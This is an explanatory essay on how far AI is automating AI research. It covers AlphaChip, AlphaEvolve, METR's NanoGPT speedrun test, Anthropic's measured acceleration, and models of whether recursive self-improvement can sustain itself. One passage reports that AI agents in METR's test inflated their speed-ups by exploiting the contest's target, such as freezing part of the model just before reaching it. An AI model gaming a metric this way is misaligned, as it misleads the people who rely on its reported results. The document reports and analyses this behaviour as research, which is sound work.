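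Goldie and colleagues cite a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing such comparisons in full, and Cheng and colleagues note that by November 2025 Google had not released all of its data and code. Both sides could be right if AlphaChip does best on Google's own blocks, because it was trained on similar ones. Google has built real chips with AlphaChip's layouts, but nobody outside the company can confirm how much better those layouts are.

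Even by Google's figures, AlphaChip's feedback loop is weak. AlphaChip's practice on one generation of chips helps it design the next, but slightly shorter wires do little to improve AlphaChip itself. Google trained the published version on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), not TPUs.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. The best correct versions go into a database, which the models draw on in the next round.

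Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists gains in several parts of Google's computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.
- A piece of code for multiplying matrices, which Gemini uses heavily, runs 23% faster, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A rewritten arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU leaves out unnecessary bits. It had to pass tests showing that it still calculated correctly.

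The second gain creates a feedback loop, because Gemini runs AlphaEvolve and AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train. But the effect is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms for the main stage of training become three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a 1% saving equals three to four days of normal progress.

The numbers also imply that the matrix code took up about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made that code infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

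Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The announcement gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the loop has become stronger.

Google has since built on AlphaEvolve, though mainly for other sciences. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) presents a prototype called Computational Discovery, which uses AlphaEvolve to generate and score thousands of versions of a program. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with computer-checked proofs to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

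### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment on the code that trains a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. He called the project autoresearch. The agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one GPU and checked how well it predicted text.

In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that together these 20 cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. They quote Karpathy as saying that the changes were real improvements he had not found by hand, but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research.

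Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, but this hardly matters because each experiment takes five minutes. Most of the successful changes adjusted existing settings. Some just changed the random seed, which sets the model's random starting point, so their gains may be luck.

Karpathy chose the goal and the measure of success. The gain did not improve the agent's next version, because the agent was working on a much smaller model that could not have done the research itself.

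### What is new since the older design software

Like each of the older chip-design programs, AlphaChip does a single task, and engineers had already automated that task. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are more general. AlphaEvolve can work on a job scheduler, a circuit or a piece of training code, if someone can write a program to score the result. It also proposes changes, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next, whereas a circuit simulator only tested what an engineer had already designed.

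People still choose the problem and decide what counts as success, as they did with the older software, and this takes work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that monitor a language model's internal signals. The researchers recommend AlphaEvolve for problems that come down to improving one or a few numbers. They typically set up a test, ran AlphaEvolve briefly, looked for reasons why the results did not carry over to new data, fixed the test and started another run.

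A better AI system is also not necessarily better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) separates an agent from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An agent can get better round after round while the improver stays the same. Google's reported gains were in its data centres, chips and models. A better Gemini may suggest better code to AlphaEvolve, but people designed the search that uses those suggestions.

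### Why gains may come in spurts

Suppose training a model requires two processes, A and B, and each accounts for half of the computing cost. AI can improve B but not A. The table starts from a total cost of 100.

| How many times cheaper B becomes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Total cost | Fall in total cost if B gets another 1% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.5% |
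| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.01% |

Even if B became free, the total cost would only halve, because process A would still cost the same. Process A is a weak link, like construction in an economy where AI has made writing almost free.

Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. At first B is a large part of the cost, so improving it makes the whole system noticeably better. The better system may then improve B faster, and for a while progress can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress stalls once A makes up nearly all of the cost, unless AI can improve A as well.

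Some parts of AI also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed on that hardware. If such code accounts for half of the total cost, doubling its speed saves only a quarter of the total. Other parts have much more room for improvement. The computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

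Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as when the goal is to run a finished model faster. Testing a new model design can take many more, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Other gains from AI research may therefore come more slowly than the early ones suggest.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person is slower and can reach the whole tree. The apples are possible improvements, and the share still unpicked is

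$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples that agents can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

For example, the agent might be able to reach 40 of the 100 apples on a tree. For the same money, it would search its part of the tree five times as fast as a person.

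| Budget, in weeks of a researcher's pay | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 35 | 33 |
| 10 | 40 | 63 |
| 20 | 40 | 86 |

The agent is better value than people for about the first four weeks. It runs out of apples after ten weeks, so running it longer achieves nothing. The best plan is to use the agent first and then switch to people. A new model that could reach 60 apples would bring another burst of progress, then another stall.

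In the apple-picking model, the agent moves the technology forward once but leaves the later pace of human research unchanged, unlike a tool that permanently makes every researcher more productive. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of between a week and a month of skilled work to a well-studied problem before stalling.

The model also explains why the same agent can achieve much more in one place than another. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix code cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements.

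In practice the bursts may blend together, because companies release new models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. Progress could also sustain itself. Cunningham and Shetty's version of the condition for this is that each doubling of an agent's ability must lead, without human help, to improvements that more than double the ability of the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current agent, which nobody has measured well.

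### METR's test on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison between AI agents and people. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

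The official record credits four of those steps to AI agents working with people. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, although one agent found that a setting in the code had had no effect for months. Many recent human contributions were no deeper, but people also produced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model, METR estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

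METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and let them work for up to five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times. None of the improvements from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 held up. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300. METR roughly estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

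The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from exploiting the contest's target, for example by freezing part of the model just before it reached that target. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs".

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could make training 1% faster for $1,000, and $14,400 if that cost $10,000. The small speed-up of 1% to 1.5% is the firmer result.

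Returns diminished less for humans than for the agents. The cost of human work for each further 1% improvement stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which implies a $\beta$ near zero over that range. METR doubts this would last, but the contrast fits the apple-picking model, in which people keep removing the same fraction of the remaining inefficiency while agents run out of improvements they can reach.

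Newer models might do much better. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like settings, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. METR also tested only agents working alone, and an agent that finds no further improvements after a 1% gain may still save a researcher many hours of coding.

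## AI doing AI research inside the laboratories

The agents in METR's NanoGPT test worked alone on one small model. Inside an AI company, researchers hand tasks to agents all day and build on the results, so the effect on research could be much larger, but it is harder to isolate. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published figures on its staff and let METR examine internal data for eleven weeks.

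### Code, experiments and decisions

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the amount had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI generates 50% of Google's new code.

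Anthropic also tests how well Claude runs experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not mean that Anthropic could train its real models 52 times faster.

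In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

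Anthropic tested whether its models could make better research decisions than its researchers. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had set off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

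The 64% covers only moments Anthropic picked because the researcher had chosen badly, so it is not the share of all research decisions on which AI beats people. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both, a model with these scores would win 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly at more than two-thirds of the moments. The rise from 51% to 64% on the test of bad choices is better evidence that the models are improving, although with 129 cases chance could move either figure by up to about eight points.

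### From more code to more research

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code may be needlessly long or not worth having. According to METR's *Notes*, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

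Eight times as much code would raise research output less than eightfold even if every line were as useful as before, because research also needs ideas, experiments and people to interpret the results. Suppose that code makes up half of the inputs to research and everything else stays the same. If extra code can readily make up for a shortage of the other inputs (σ = 1 in the task model), eight times as much code multiplies research output by 2.8. If it can hardly make up for such a shortage (σ = 0.2), output rises by only 19%. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves.

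Economists use the term "uplift" for the factor by which AI tools multiply people's output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff to estimate their own uplift. The median answer among 130 people was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

A fourfold uplift is a very strong claim, because AI would have to remove three-quarters of all the hours a project takes, including those spent on meetings, reading and thinking. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a tool that made coding instantaneous would only double output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly interprets the claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely.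 In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true uplift at about 1.6, which Todd thinks would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.2. Overall progress speeds up less because it also depends on computing power.

Some of the gap probably comes from work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the work was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, it therefore asked about gains in speed and in value separately. It also warned that people struggle to answer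 such complicated numerical questions accurately.

### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers do not need to ask people what they would have done without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

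Those tools are now obsolete, and the slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

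METR's second trial probably understates the gain, because the people and tasks that AI helped most tended to stay out of it. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

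METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its second trial was very weak evidence of how much. Neither trial tested AI researchers, so the main lesson for the laboratories is that self-reports of speedup can be unreliable. Programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, although they had chosen the tasks themselves and knew the projects well.

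Staff surveys can also understate what AI can do. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In a review published in May, METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

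### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure whether the company's models are improving faster. METR tried this between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine Anthropic's data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and to hold about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

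The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. Since then, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of difficulty among the test tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Chips avoid this problem because transistors can be counted. A test score has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may represent more or less progress than the same gain near the bottom.

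The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

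METR combined these results with the interviews and confidential evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They added that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other AI developers go faster. The company also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities,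 before METR had reached any conclusion. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The assessment did make some more information public. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

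Anthropic's safety rules define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment.

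### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On its central figures, Anthropic would be progressing at twice the old rate with AI and about 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI has added about 25% to the old pace if the true acceleration is 1.3 times, and 160% if it is 3 times.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

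METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But a laboratory also uses computing power to test ideas before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. The argument uses a model by Greenblatt:

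$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If research compute stayed the same, labour would have to become 3.5 times as effective for progress to double. If compute also doubled, labour would only have to double, and it would account for 55% of the acceleration. AI's share would be smaller than that if new staff supplied some of the labour. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

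For self-improvement, it matters that the extra computing power came from outside the loop, because Anthropic had to pay for it and chip makers had to build it. AI could still reasonably get some credit for that computing power in an explanation of why Anthropic sped up, since AI made the purchase worthwhile.

Anthropic staff also took informal polls on Slack about how much AI sped up their own work. In February the median answer was twofold, for Opus 4.6. In October the average answer was about 12 times, for the company's strongest internal model. METR gave these polls very little weight, and the people and questions differed between them. If the sixfold rise were real, the company's overall progress should have sped up by far more than METR found, unless something other than its researchers' speed was limiting it.

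### What people still do

At Anthropic, people mostly choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also review code, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so review has become a bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past failures of claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

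METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test that gave AI agents questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design a study to answer each question, run it and interpret the results. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded them. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question and starting again when an approach had failed.

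Those agents had no score to aim for, unlike AlphaEvolve and the agents that reached 97% in Anthropic's experiment. Salvaggio thinks the difference comes from training, because developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the tests behind METR's estimate also have answers a computer can check. Progress on open-ended research may therefore be slower than the index suggests.

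Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through great insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On this view, people can spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude does the rest. But Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. People still do most of the work of choosing among them, and choosing well becomes more valuable as carrying them out gets easier.

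AI may soon do more of the AI research inside laboratories. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, although a Claude model judged the results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on an Anthropic test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, and a model Anthropic had not released scored 62.8%. But such scores are becoming less informative. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models.

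### The second question for AI and for chips

The second of the four questions was whether a technology's products are used in the research that improves it, and for what share of the tasks. AI is used in AI research, and at Anthropic it now does most of the programming and much of the experimental work. Nobody has published what share of all research tasks it does. The figures Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to release include the share of technical advances that AI produces and how research budgets are divided between people, data and computing.

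| Part of the research | Chips | AI at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed technical work | Software does nearly all the calculation and layout | Claude writes over 80% of merged code |
| Testing ideas | Software simulates designs, and people test new materials and processes in factories | Agents can run whole experiments on computers |
| Proposing the next step | People, except in narrow tasks such as layout | Agents make some proposals, and people usually decide |
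| Choosing problems and judging results | People | Mostly people |

Experts disagree about how new this is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that some observers see a path to full automation, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The bottom row of the table supports the second view, since people direct the work in both fields.

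The other rows support the first group. Chip-design software made larger chips possible but didn't reduce the number of engineers needed to design them. Claude writes code that Anthropic's engineers were writing themselves in 2024, and it can work on almost any part of the programming. Its share of that work rose from almost nothing to more than four-fifths in about 15 months, while chip designers spent decades automating one task after another. Because AI researchers test most of their ideas on computers, an agent can run an entire experiment. No chip-design program can do that for a new way of etching silicon.

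## Whether the AI loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself

An agent that can run an entire experiment makes AI research faster, but after every improvement it finds, the remaining problems are harder. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to meeting this condition.

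### The 15% threshold

Their calculation multiplies three numbers. AI meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if the product is above 1.

- The return to research, $r$, is about 1. On a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading laboratories and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of research has brought about one doubling of efficiency.
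- The rise in research effort per unit of capability is unknown. The unit is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and research effort includes people, computing for experiments and AI systems that do research.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when the computation used to train it grows by a factor of 2.72 (the constant $e$), which is 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

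With $r$ at 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. Doubling efficiency adds only 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.5} = \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 15\%$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

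### From a fourfold uplift to 9%

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at that time. For 2026 they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the product of the three numbers is

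$$1 \times \frac{\ln 4}{16} \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

The uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the product to reach 1.

Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high. The staff probably overestimated their uplift, and research also needs computing power, so making people four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, research effort roughly doubles, and the rise per point falls to about 5%. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the test score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

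But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the value of a point had risen steadily from zero, the last of the 16 points would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. With labour's weight at 0.55, it would be worth just under 10%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

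OpenAI's use of its own computers also suggests that AI is becoming more valuable in research. In the six months to July 2026, the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold. However, if total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency is not, the return to research has fallen below 1.

The return $r$ could also be higher than 1. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for the main stage of training the largest models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. A tenfold gain would put $r$ at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9%.

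Another way to estimate the unknown number is from spending. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models gives the rise in total research effort. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share must be just over half to reach the threshold. If it is worth only 15%, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share.

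### Forethought's estimates for a fully automated laboratory

Forethought asked in March 2025 what would happen once AI did all the research on AI. It gave rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration without the others.

| Feedback loop | What AI would do | Return to research (r) | Odds of sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training methods and data | About 1 | 50% |
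| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways to make them | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Build more chips and chip factories, using robots | Above 1 | 80% |

Forethought estimates a 75% chance that the AI loop could accelerate by itself if AI improves both software and chip technology, and a 90% chance if it also improves chip production. These estimates don't account for regulation or a deliberate decision to slow down.

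The software estimate comes from comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software is probably improving faster. The return was about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation. These figures measure only efficiency, so Forethought raises its estimate because better software also makes AI more capable, then lowers it because experiments need computing power. One of its studies gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and another gives a range of 0.5 to 2. Both ranges extend well above and below 1, so the odds are about even.

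For chip technology, Forethought starts from its estimate of about 3 for the return to thinking alone. It doubles this to about 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then cuts it to 4 because returns are falling. The doubling is little more than a guess, but the return would stay above 1 without it.

Chip production depends less on new ideas. No robots can yet do all the work involved, but if they could build everything in a chip factory, including more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much. That would give a return of 1, and any improvement in the robots would raise it. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, though in the past innovation has more than made up for shortages.

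Forethought agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the return to research on software is about 1. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different amounts of research automation. In the fully automated laboratory that Forethought assumes, doubling the efficiency of the software at least doubles research labour. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures for 2026, doubling algorithmic efficiency raised research effort by at most 48%. Both estimates could be right if the AI loop is now below the threshold for accelerating by itself and rises to about that threshold as AI takes over the remaining research work.

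### Naam's estimate

The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes that, on current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56 would have to grow only 1.8-fold. Naam credits their model for his chart of the loop's strength, and using a lower uplift in that model is enough to produce a range like his. The table uses the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6, both over the same 16 points.

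| Uplift | Weight of labour in research | Return to research (r) | Product of the three numbers | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.18 | Already strong enough |

The result therefore depends on how much AI helps researchers and how fast algorithms are improving, and outsiders have only rough estimates of either.

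The economics writer Noah Smith summarises Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less, and faster progress requires exponentially more money and computing power. He saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but he published this in September, before METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Smith also cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

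A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose that outside inputs such as researchers and chips keep growing at a constant rate. If the three numbers multiply to $p$, and $p$ is below 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast as it would without the loop. That is 1.1 times as fast if $p$ is 0.1, 2.3 times if it is 0.56 and ten times if it is 0.9. On METR's central figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A loop with $p$ at 0.4 would eventually produce that ratio, but progress would slow down again if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

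In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model from the study of unstable systems. The model has a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows with each round of development. Just above 1, this growth is so slow that a laboratory could cross the threshold without noticing. A laboratory could also make rapid progress while still below the threshold by spending more.

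Burtsev's model also allows an industry to cross the threshold before any single company does. Suppose that each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.5 from the other's published research, shared tools and departing staff. The pair then has a reproduction number of 1.1, which an estimate for Anthropic alone could miss.

### Computing power as a weak link

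An AI researcher usually has to train models to find out whether an idea works. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas while the number of chips stayed the same, the company could test only a small fraction of them.

The effect on research again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing 0.45, and research labour grows a hundredfold with no new chips. Research output rises nearly 13-fold if σ is 1, but only 2.2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.2-fold if σ is 0.2. If σ is low, even full automation would bring one jump in the pace of research and little further acceleration.

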